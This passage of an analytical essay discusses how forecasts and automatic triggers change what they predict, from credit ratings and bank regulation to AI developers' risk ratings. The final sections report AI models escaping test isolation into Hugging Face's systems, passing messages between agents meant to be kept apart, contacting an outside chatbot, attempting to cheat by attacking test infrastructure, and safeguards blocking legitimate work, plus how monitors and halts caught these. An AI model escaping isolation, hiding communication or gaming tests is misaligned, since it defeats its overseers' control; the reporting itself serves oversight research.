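A forecaster can also avoid the problem by making a separate forecast for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 as an example. Suppose a large outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak exceeds 50%. As with the hospital that gave extra care above a 50% threshold, no single forecast can be right. But the forecaster can predict an outbreak without distancing and none with it, and both predictions are correct whatever the government decides.

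This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it mentions. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, there may be no outbreak even without official distancing.

Similarly, a credit rating agency could publish two estimates for the firm in the refinancing example, an 8% risk of default at 4% interest and a 24% risk at 12%. Both would be correct, and the agency would no longer have to choose between them. But lenders would still not know which interest rate the firm would end up paying, which is what they most need to know when they depend on one another.

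Rewarding conditional forecasts for accuracy can also encourage false ones, because nobody can check the forecast for an option that nobody chose. Suppose one treatment cures 50% of patients and another cures 25%, and a doctor always picks the one with the better forecast. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to the better treatment and has an average squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead says the better treatment cures only 20%, the doctor picks the worse one, and the error falls to 0.19 because the worse treatment's results are easier to predict. Fewer patients recover, but the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated because only the accurate 25% forecast can be checked.

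Boeken and colleagues describe several solutions, each with its own conditions:

- Pay the forecaster according to how well patients do. The forecaster then wants the doctor to choose the better treatment, but has no reason to report its exact chance of success. Adding a small reward for accuracy fixes this, provided that it is worth less than the difference between the treatments. Whoever pays must therefore know roughly how large that difference is.
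- Subtract the error that no forecaster could avoid, estimated from several patients who had the same treatment. This removes the reward for lying about the better treatment. It does not add a penalty, because the forecast for the treatment the doctor chose is still correct.
- Choose treatments partly at random, and give more weight to the results of rarely chosen ones. This can expose a false forecast for either treatment, but some patients will get the one with the worse forecast.

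### What an evaluation should report

An honest evaluation should let readers work out what people did because of the score, and what would have happened otherwise. It should report at least the following, much of which van Geloven and colleagues or Yang and colleagues also recommend:

- **The decision:** which decision the score is meant to inform, when people make it, whom it affects, and which outcome the score predicts over what period.
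- **The action policy in force:** who received which treatment when developers collected their data, and what people did at each score during the evaluation, including any threshold.
- **Actual use:** how often people saw the score, how often they followed it, and how often the action they chose took place.
- **Outcomes under the alternative:** how many people died, defaulted or dropped out with the score, and an estimate of how many would have done so without it, with a margin of error.
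- **The source of that estimate:** whether it comes from randomisation, a threshold or statistical adjustment, and why the assumptions behind it are reasonable.
- **Effects on different groups:** results for people at different levels of risk, especially those who lost a treatment or a loan because of their score.
- **Accuracy before and after use:** calibration and AUC from before anyone acted on the score, kept apart from later figures, and separate results for people who received different treatments.
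- **Retraining:** which versions of the model people used and when, and how much of the training data came from people whose treatment an earlier version had influenced.

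## How should an automatic trigger be designed?

A rating trigger like Enron's lets lenders demand large sums soon after an agency lowers a company's rating. The people who write a trigger can make it less abrupt by spreading the action over several steps, using more than one score, having an official review each case, delaying the effect or keeping the score private. All of these choices have drawbacks, and banks and stock markets provide some evidence of how serious they are.

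### One large step or several small ones

Suppose a firm has 10 in cash and a downgrade allows its lenders to demand 13. If they demand it all at once, the firm fails. If they can demand only 3.25 each quarter, and the firm raises 2 each quarter by selling assets, it pays the full 13 and ends the year with 5. It would survive if it raised at least 0.75 a quarter.

Gradual steps are worse for the lenders if the firm is beyond saving. Suppose it loses 2 a quarter instead of raising 2. It makes the first payment of 3.25 and has 4.75 left. By the second payment it has only 2.75, so the lenders get 6 in total. If they had demanded everything on the first day, they would have shared 10. Staged payments therefore suit a firm that is short of cash but not one that is steadily losing money. Lenders often can't tell which kind a firm is, and people still disagree about which kind AIG was when its partners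 called for collateral.

A contract can also spread the steps over the rating scale. Herpfer and Maturana cite a $2.25 billion credit facility with five interest rates that Disney arranged in 2005. A cut from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, and a cut from A to A- at most about $225,000 a year. A fall from the best step to the worst would have added only about $4.2 million a year. The drawback is that more grades then matter to the borrower, as happened when American insurance regulators moved to 20 rating categories and made almost every notch valuable.

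### Bonds that convert when a share price falls

A large step causes another problem if the score depends on whether people expect the trigger to go off. Economists discovered this when they designed contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares when a bank gets into trouble. The bank then no longer has to repay them, so it is less likely to fail. Many proposals used the bank's share price as the trigger, because share prices react to bad news faster than accounts do. But the share price also depends on whether investors expect the bonds to convert.

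Prescott's *Contingent Capital* (2011) shows how an automatic trigger can go wrong. In a scaled-up version of its example, a bank has 1 million shares and owes $100 million on bonds that convert into shares if the share price is $150 or less.

| Total value of the bank | New shares if the bonds convert | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Prices that fit the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
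| $280 million | 1,000,000 | $180 | $140 | Both |
| $240 million | 500,000 | $140 | $160 | Neither |

In the top row, investors who expect no conversion will pay $180, so the bonds don't convert. Investors who expect conversion will pay only $140, so the bonds do convert. This bank has two equilibria, like the firm for which a high and a low rating could both be accurate. In the bottom row, conversion helps the existing shareholders. A price of $140 should trigger conversion, but conversion would raise the price to $160, which is too high to trigger it, so no price is consistent with the rule.

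Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang found both problems in a fuller model, but later work suggests that two prices are less common than they thought. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error in one of Sundaresan and Wang's theorems and showed that there can be a single price even when conversion penalises shareholders. Glasserman and Nouri (2016), in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure*, found that two prices are largely impossible if investors can trade continuously, because the price adjusts gradually as conversion becomes more likely. Their result requires that conversion hurt shareholders, so it does not cover designs like the one in the bottom row.

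Prescott proposes letting the number of new shares rise gradually as the price falls. In one version, the bonds convert into about 667,000 shares at a price of $150, 1.3 million at $100 and 3.2 million at $50. Each bank then has only one possible share price: $180 for the bank worth $280 million and $125 for the bank worth $240 million. Because the price no longer jumps when the bonds begin to convert, investors' expectations can't push it across the trigger. But this formula works for a bank whose value everyone knows, and finding one that works for a real bank would be much harder.

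Nobody has tested these designs on real banks. According to Prescott's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (Cleveland Fed, 2018), all the convertible bonds banks had issued by then had triggers based on accounting measures of capital instead of market prices. The evidence on price triggers comes from laboratory markets, in which students traded an asset worth between $2 and $8. If the median price fell below $5, a conversion changed the asset's value by $2. Prices often differed from the asset's value, and conversions often happened when they should not have. Prescott reports that in some ranges of value, the trigger gave the wrong result more than half the time. Most errors occurred when the value was near the threshold, and the trigger worked well further away.

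### Automatic action or an official's decision

The main argument for automatic triggers is that officials tend to wait too long. Closing a bank or replacing its managers causes immediate trouble, while waiting might allow the bank to recover. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reviewed 72 American banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work with the banks informally. In about half the cases, their efforts neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the problem.

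Later that year, Congress created prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to intervene as a bank's capital falls. The OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) sets out the current thresholds for national banks. The table shows two of the main capital measures.

| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of all assets | Main consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
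| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 5 or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | The same |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 | Below 4 | A plan to raise capital, usually within 45 days, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 | Below 3 | At least one stronger measure |
| Critically undercapitalised | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | The authorities can close the bank |

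The U.S. rule on bank capital combines automatic action with judgement. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan, and it can't expand into new business without approval. Once the bank is significantly undercapitalised, the regulator must take further action, but it can choose from a list in the U.S. Code that includes making the bank sell shares, limiting the interest it pays on deposits and dismissing its directors.

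The results have been disappointing. The Cleveland Fed reports that losses at commercial banks that failed in the financial crisis averaged around 25% of their assets, even though their capital on paper was still positive on average when regulators closed them. According to American Banker, a GAO review found that prompt corrective action had done little since 2008 to reduce the insurance fund's losses on failed banks, compared with failed banks that had not gone through it. That comparison understates the rule's benefits because it leaves out any banks the rule helped to save, but it does show that the rule often forced regulators to act too late.

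The laboratory-market experiments also compared a fixed trigger with human judgement. In some sessions, students playing regulators looked at the market price and decided whether to convert. The fixed trigger made fewer mistakes when conversion increased the value of the asset, and the students made fewer when conversion reduced it. Davis and Prescott (2017), in *Fixed Prices and Regulatory Discretion as Triggers for Contingent Capital Conversion*, found that the students' advantage was especially clear in sessions that gave them a financial reason not to convert. So discretion is not always worse, even when officials have a reason to hesitate. However, the students did not face bank managers who lobbied them or politicians who might blame them for a bank's collapse.

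### One score or several

A second score can catch cases that the first one misses. Suppose each of two scores misses 20% of the banks that will fail and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either score can set off the trigger, it misses only 4% of failing banks but wrongly flags nearly 10% of sound ones. If both scores must flag a bank, the trigger wrongly flags only 0.25% of sound banks but misses 36% of failing ones. Acting on either score makes sense when delay is the greater danger, but requiring both makes more sense when the action could itself ruin a sound bank.

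Prompt corrective action uses several measures, and a low result on any one of them puts a bank in a lower category. But they all measure capital, so they tend to miss the same banks. A bank's accounts may not show a loss until long after it makes bad loans, and a bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash. Prescott notes that Washington Mutual counted as well capitalised when regulators closed it in September 2008 because of liquidity problems.

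The same thing happened in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank failed. Both had looked strong on the measures that set off prompt corrective action. At the end of 2022, the main capital ratio was 12% at SVB's parent company and 10% at Signature, while a bank needs 6.5% on that measure to count as well capitalised. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that examiners had raised concerns about how the banks managed risk and access to cash as early as 2018. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action against SVB in the summer of 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised Signature, took its first enforcement action the day before the bank failed, and ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that it did not substantially cut the bank's supervisory rating until then either. The two failures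 cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion.

GAO therefore wants Congress to add triggers based on factors other than capital, such as interest-rate exposure, heavy concentration in one kind of asset, and poor management. FDIC officials thought such triggers would help banks avoid the mistakes behind the 2023 failures and would cost little to introduce. But they also warned that the next crisis might have different causes, and that the public might see explicit triggers as limits on lending. Federal Reserve officials worried that more specific enforcement criteria would leave examiners less room to respond to new risks. These objections are a good reason to keep some discretion alongside a rule, but a weaker reason to have no rule, because examiners at both banks noticed the danger and still acted too slowly. Congress had not adopted the proposal by February 2026, and in August the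 Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures, according to GAO.

### Acting at once or after a delay

A delay before a trigger takes effect gives people time to correct a wrong score or raise money, but it also gives others time to sell or withdraw their money. Stock exchanges have learned this from circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the rule within days of introducing it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts did not stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

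Part of the explanation may be that people make a halt more likely by trying to avoid it. If the index is down 6% and an investor needs cash by tomorrow, it is safer to sell now than to risk a halt at 7%. When many investors do this, the index reaches 7% sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), trading surges and prices swing more widely as the market approaches the threshold, and the wider swings make a halt more likely. The paper's data support these predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) also finds signs of a magnet effect that grows stronger near the threshold, though it relies on a small group of stocks.

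This is reasonable evidence that an approaching halt changes how people trade, but it doesn't show that the circuit breaker caused China's losses, because we can't tell from two days of panic how far prices would have fallen without the rule. China's thresholds also seem to have been too close together. Once the market had fallen 5%, it needed to fall only 2 more percentage points to close for the day. One possible improvement is to base the halt on a measure that gives people less reason to rush to sell before it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that the magnet effect would be weaker if the halt depended on how much prices were swinging instead of how far they had fallen.

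Staged payments prevent a run only if they apply to every lender who might withdraw. Suppose the firm with 10 in cash has a schedule covering lenders owed 13, but another lender can demand 9 at any time. That lender will probably demand it at once, leaving the firm with 1, which is too little for the first scheduled payment of 3.25. Similarly, 45 days is a sensible time for a bank to plan how to raise capital, but far too long if its depositors can withdraw their money in an afternoon.

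Officials can misuse a delay too. When the Cleveland Fed's student regulators could pay to wait for better information, they did so too often, because they wanted to avoid a wrong conversion.

### Public or private scores

Keeping a score private can prevent a panic. US rules generally bar banks from advertising their prompt corrective action category, and examiners keep their ratings of banks confidential. If SVB's examiners had published their concerns about its access to cash, depositors might have withdrawn their money earlier, and the warning would have looked like a correct prediction.

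Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when officials are slow. SVB's depositors could not see that examiners had issued 13 demands for immediate attention between 2020 and 2022. If the news does come out, it comes all at once, as when Enron revealed a trigger that even the rating agencies had not known about. A public score gives people time to adjust and may encourage better behaviour. In a theoretical model, Sahuguet (2025) finds that managers work hardest, and firms are worth the most, when a single rating is available to the whole market instead of sold privately to investors.

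A reasonable compromise is to publish the rule and its thresholds in advance but keep an individual score private for a short, fixed time while someone checks it. Publishing the score and what officials did about it afterwards would reveal unnecessary delays. The private period would work badly for a trigger based on a market price, because investors can watch the price themselves.

### When the rater knows what the score will trigger

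An automatic trigger takes the decision away from the lender or official who would otherwise make it, but someone still has to produce the score. If a bad score has severe consequences, that person has a reason to avoid giving it.

The generous adjustments Kraft found in Moody's treatment of companies with rating-based loans may be a sign of this. They also appeared when those companies suffered an economic shock. But companies that choose such loans may differ from others in ways that justify gentler treatment, so this comparison alone does not prove that Moody's was favouring them.

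Herpfer and Maturana have stronger evidence, because they could compare the same loan at different times. The cost of a company's next downgrade depends on its position on the pricing grid, so it changes as the company's rating changes. When that cost was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, the chance of a downgrade was 0.67 percentage points (26%) lower per quarter. Over a year, that would reduce the chance from about 10% to about 7%. The effect also appeared after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly hide their troubles. It stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016, despite the financial crisis and the agencies' later settlements with the US government.

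These triggers were mild. The median downgrade in the data would have cost the company about $520,000 a year. If a cost of that size can influence an agency, a trigger that could bankrupt the company might influence it more. But investors watch the most important thresholds closely, and an obvious favour there could damage an agency's reputation. Kraft found that agencies were less generous near the investment-grade line, although Herpfer and Maturana found that they were reluctant to downgrade regardless of a company's initial rating. Nobody has measured how agencies respond to the harshest triggers, so the claim that such triggers corrupt ratings most is plausible but unproven.

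Both studies suggest ways to keep a trigger from distorting the score. Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies were most reluctant to downgrade when their own rating decided the interest rate, either because it was the only rating or because it was the better of two. Kraft found that ratings were less generous when Fitch also rated the company. A contract could use the middle of three ratings, so that one agency's reluctance matters less. Smaller steps in the interest rate also help, because no single downgrade then costs the client much. It would also help if the scored company did not choose or pay the rater. Banks can still distort a trigger based on their own accounts by delaying the recording of losses.

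### When is automatic action better?

Automatic action makes sense when waiting does more harm than acting unnecessarily. Suppose 100 banks fall below a threshold, and 80 of them need intervention while the other 20 would recover without it. An automatic rule intervenes in all 100. Officials with discretion spare 15 of the 20 that would recover, but act too late on 40 of the 80 that need intervention. If each delay costs $50 million and each unnecessary intervention costs $10 million, the rule's errors cost $200 million and the officials' errors cost $2.05 billion. With these error rates, the rule remains cheaper until an unnecessary intervention costs about $133 million.

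Automatic action is most attractive when the action does little harm or is easy to reverse, and when officials have a record of waiting too long. Requiring a bank to write a plan to raise capital meets the first condition, because a sound bank loses little by writing one. Demanding immediate repayment doesn't meet that condition, because a firm bankrupted by a mistaken rating can't simply reopen once the agency corrects it.

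The score also has to give warning early enough for the action to help, which bank capital often does not. It should be hard for the scored party to manipulate, and the rater should not lose money by giving a bad score. People's expectation of the action should not push the score across the threshold, as can happen when share prices near a circuit breaker. A score that fails these tests may still be a good reason to investigate, but it should not trigger a severe action by itself.

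When only some of the conditions hold, a rule can make action the default but let officials stop it if they give a reason. The FDIC moved toward this in August 2023. If a bank has not fixed a serious problem by the end of an examination cycle, examiners must now consider enforcement and, if they decide against it, justify the decision in writing to regional managers. GAO calculates that this requirement would have made examiners consider action against Signature as early as 2019, four years before it failed, though they could still have decided to wait.

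## Could risk ratings of AI models raise or lower the risk they measure?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models now rate their own models. A company tests whether a new model could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and compares the results with a threshold it has published. If the model crosses the threshold, the company has promised to add stronger safeguards. These ratings measure what a model could do if nothing stopped it. They are not quite risk scores, because the chance of harm also depends on who can use the model and which safeguards it has.

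| Rating | Who scores | What follows | How automatic it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level | OpenAI | Safeguards during development and before release | The company's own policy requires safeguards, and its leaders decide whether they are sufficient |
| Anthropic's biology thresholds | Anthropic | Filters on risky requests, and fewer filters only for vetted users | Anthropic decides |
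| EU training compute threshold | The developer counts, and the European Commission oversees | Legal duties to test the model, reduce risks and report incidents | The law presumes a risk, but the developer can contest it |
| Proposed US powers | A new federal regulator | The government could block a model | Officials would decide |

### OpenAI's rating of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will release a model rated High only with sufficient safeguards. A model rated Critical needs them during development too, even if the company never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

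- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

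OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first model to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and taken full control of a well-protected operating system.

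The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later tested the released model, GPT-6 Astra, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models.

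The test is mainly relevant to the second condition, and it covered only one simulated network. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, also found a large improvement, with success on its "Hard" challenges rising from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Deciding whether a model can attack "many" well-protected systems still takes judgement.

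Critical is also the top of OpenAI's scale. The median cost of breaking into AISI's network fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, but the rating stayed the same. A credit rating agency has about 20 grades to record such a change.

The most automatic parts of OpenAI's system respond to what a model does, whatever its risk rating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models off the internet. If a monitor detects that a model has reached it, the system stops the work automatically, and a central control can halt a model's output within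 35 seconds of an order to stop.

### Anthropic, the EU and Congress

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, judges "with some uncertainty" that the model reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

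Anthropic releases each of these models in two forms. Claude Fable has strong filters and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer filters. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rating therefore affects who can use which abilities, not only whether a model is released.

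How a company handles doubt can matter as much as where it puts the threshold. OpenAI asked whether it could rule out the higher level, and acted when it could not. Anthropic's best judgement was that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher level. If evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, a company that must rule out the higher level would apply the stricter safeguards, while one that goes by the more likely answer would not.

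The EU AI Act uses a cruder score. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, this number is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and about 1.02 × 10²⁵ on 17 trillion, which is above it. The developer of the second model would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

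The compute used to train a model is easy to count and hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the EU rule, and notes that the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on compute thresholds.

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the news outlet Transformer. The proposals, none of which is law, would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require officials to approve an advanced model before its release. If officials instead had only the power to block a release, the model would come out unless they acted, and bank regulators with that kind of discretion have often waited too long.

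### How a rating could change the risk

A rating can change the risk through the safeguards it triggers, the burdens it imposes and the people who read it. In the table, "observed" means someone has documented the effect, "partly supported" means there is evidence for part of the argument, and "conjectural" means the argument is plausible but has no direct evidence.

| Possible effect | Change in risk | Evidence |
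| --- | --- | --- |
| A high rating leads to stronger safeguards | Lower | Observed |
| Those safeguards prevent serious harm | Lower | Partly supported |
| Testing a model with reduced safeguards causes an incident | Higher | Observed |
| Developers give low scores to avoid the consequences | Higher | Conjectural |
| Developers loosen thresholds or safeguards that cost too much | Higher | Partly supported |
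| Delays and costs lead to more spending on safety | Lower | Partly supported |
| Delays send users to less careful rivals | Higher | Conjectural |
| Safeguards get in the way of people defending computer systems | Higher | Partly supported |
| Publicity attracts misuse | Higher | Conjectural |
| Publicity prompts defenders to prepare | Lower | Partly supported |

### Safeguards and a quiet record

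Astra's rating clearly led to stronger safeguards, though it was not the only cause. In July 2026, other OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the rating and the break-in as reasons for slowing down. The dates help separate their effects. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of the break-in. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, after concluding on 7 August that the model might be Critical.

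Most of the evidence that these safeguards reduce harm comes from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that were designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

A 91.5% refusal rate would not be enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses filters outside the model and looks for suspicious accounts.

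Monitoring has caught at least one real escape. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. The episode suggests that monitoring can limit an incident, but it does not show that a catastrophe would otherwise have followed.

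If the safeguards work, a dangerous model may never cause a disaster, and its rating will look like a false alarm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per year of causing a severe attack without safeguards and a 0.1% chance with them. The chance of five attack-free years would be 95.1% without safeguards and 99.5% with them. Someone who started out thinking the safeguards were equally likely to work or do nothing would, after five attack-free years, put the chance that they worked at only 51%. The lack of attacks therefore can't prove that the rating was wrong or that the safeguards worked.

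AISI partly avoided this problem by turning the cyber safeguards off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) warns that the results therefore do not describe the models as the public uses them. This is close to prediction under intervention, with one estimate of what a model can do without safeguards and another of what it can do with them. The first estimate stays valid when the safeguards work. But to know the chance of an attack, a regulator would still need the second estimate and information about how many people would try.

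### When the test itself causes harm

Testing a model's full abilities requires weaker safeguards, and weakening them can cause the kind of harm the rating is meant to prevent. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test of cyber abilities for which, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards. Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. They got out of the test environment through an internal service for sharing software packages, which they had also used to pass messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

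This is the clearest case so far of a rating process raising the risk it measures. It was not a self-fulfilling prediction, because the harm came from measuring the risk, not from anyone's response to a score. Reading a company's accounts cannot bankrupt it, so credit rating agencies have no equivalent problem.

Isolation reduces this danger but does not remove it. OpenAI believes the safeguards it then had on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but turning them all on would have changed what the test measured. The need for secure testing also gives developers and governments a reason to limit who may run the most dangerous tests, which makes independent checks harder to arrange.

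### Pressure on scores and thresholds

A developer that rates its own model has a reason to avoid a rating that delays the release. Credit rating agencies seem to hesitate before downgrades that would cost their clients money, even though the agency and the client are separate companies. The developer is both the rater and the company being rated, chooses the tests, and can decide what phrases such as "well-protected" mean in practice.

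The public record does not show a developer giving a falsely low score, and OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating it had. But that rating is weak evidence of honesty, because its consequences were bearable. OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient for release 25 days after it first announced that Astra might be Critical. No developer is yet known to have given a rating that would keep an important model off the market for years. A high rating can also be good advertising because it certifies that a model is unusually powerful, a benefit that a borrower does not get from a downgrade.

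In September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. The delay shows some willingness to lose time and sales for safety, but it was based on the model's behaviour in tests, not a new capability rating.

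Developers can also change the thresholds or the consequences of crossing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. A revision can make a threshold stricter, looser or merely clearer, so a change in wording is not evidence that the threshold was weakened. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to establish that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but it would again make that judgment itself.

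There is better evidence that inconvenience leads developers to loosen safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic expected some harmless requests to be caught too. Two months later, it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

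Whether that raised the risk depends on which blocks Anthropic removed. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 blocked requests are dangerous. If Anthropic removed 850 blocks, all on harmless requests, the risk would not change. If it removed 850 at random, eight or nine dangerous requests would get through. Anthropic targeted false alarms and kept blocking requests in fields such as virology and toxicology, so the actual change was probably much closer to the first case.

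The EU's threshold might tempt a developer to stop training just below 10²⁵ operations, much as a company in 1936 sold fewer bonds to stay within the investment grades. Stopping early could make the model less capable and therefore safer. But the developer could use better data or methods to make the model more capable with the same compute, and it would then be as dangerous as one above the threshold. Both responses are conjectural.

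### Delay, money and rivals

A downgrade can harm a borrower by taking away the money it needs to recover. A high risk rating could similarly harm an AI developer if it delayed a release and left the developer with less to spend on safety.

So far, risk ratings seem to have increased spending on safety rather than reduced it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources towards safety when it paused training. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. The July break-in contributed to all of these changes, so nobody can say how much of the spending was due to the rating. A developer much smaller than OpenAI might respond to the same costs by cutting its safety team.

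Competition could raise total risk if careful developers lose users to careless ones. Suppose 100 people use a model that carries 2 units of risk per user, and new safeguards would reduce this to 1. A rival's model carries 3. If the delay from adding the safeguards leads 40 users to switch to the rival, total risk falls from 200 to 180, with 60 users at 1 unit each and 40 at 3. If 50 switch, the total stays at 200, and if more than 50 switch, it rises. Nobody has measured how many users actually leave after a rating, or whether the rivals they choose are riskier.

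OpenAI appears to take the problem seriously. It has called for developers to set the pace of development together, with government backing, and has said it will argue for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Shared rules would reduce the penalty for honest ratings, though a company that had fallen behind might also favour them for selfish reasons.

Safeguards can also raise risk by blocking the people who repair security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work by mistake, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect some defensive work and planned to widen access for defenders after the first tests. There is no estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired because of these interruptions.

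### Publicity

A published rating could attract criminals by showing them which model is worth the effort of misusing or stealing. AISI's results include a price. However, criminals would learn about a model's abilities soon after its release anyway, and AISI's results came from a version without the cyber safeguards that a person using the public version would first have to get past. No source here links an attack to the publication of a rating.

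Publishing a rating also warns defenders. After AISI's December report, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, Constantin reports. If they did, the rating may have made successful attacks less likely. But their response is harder to document than the warning, and organisations often know about a flaw long before they repair it.

### Training text that predicts misbehaviour

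A prediction about AI could also come true because a model learned from it. Language models learn from text that includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or attack people, and they might come to treat such behaviour as normal for an AI.

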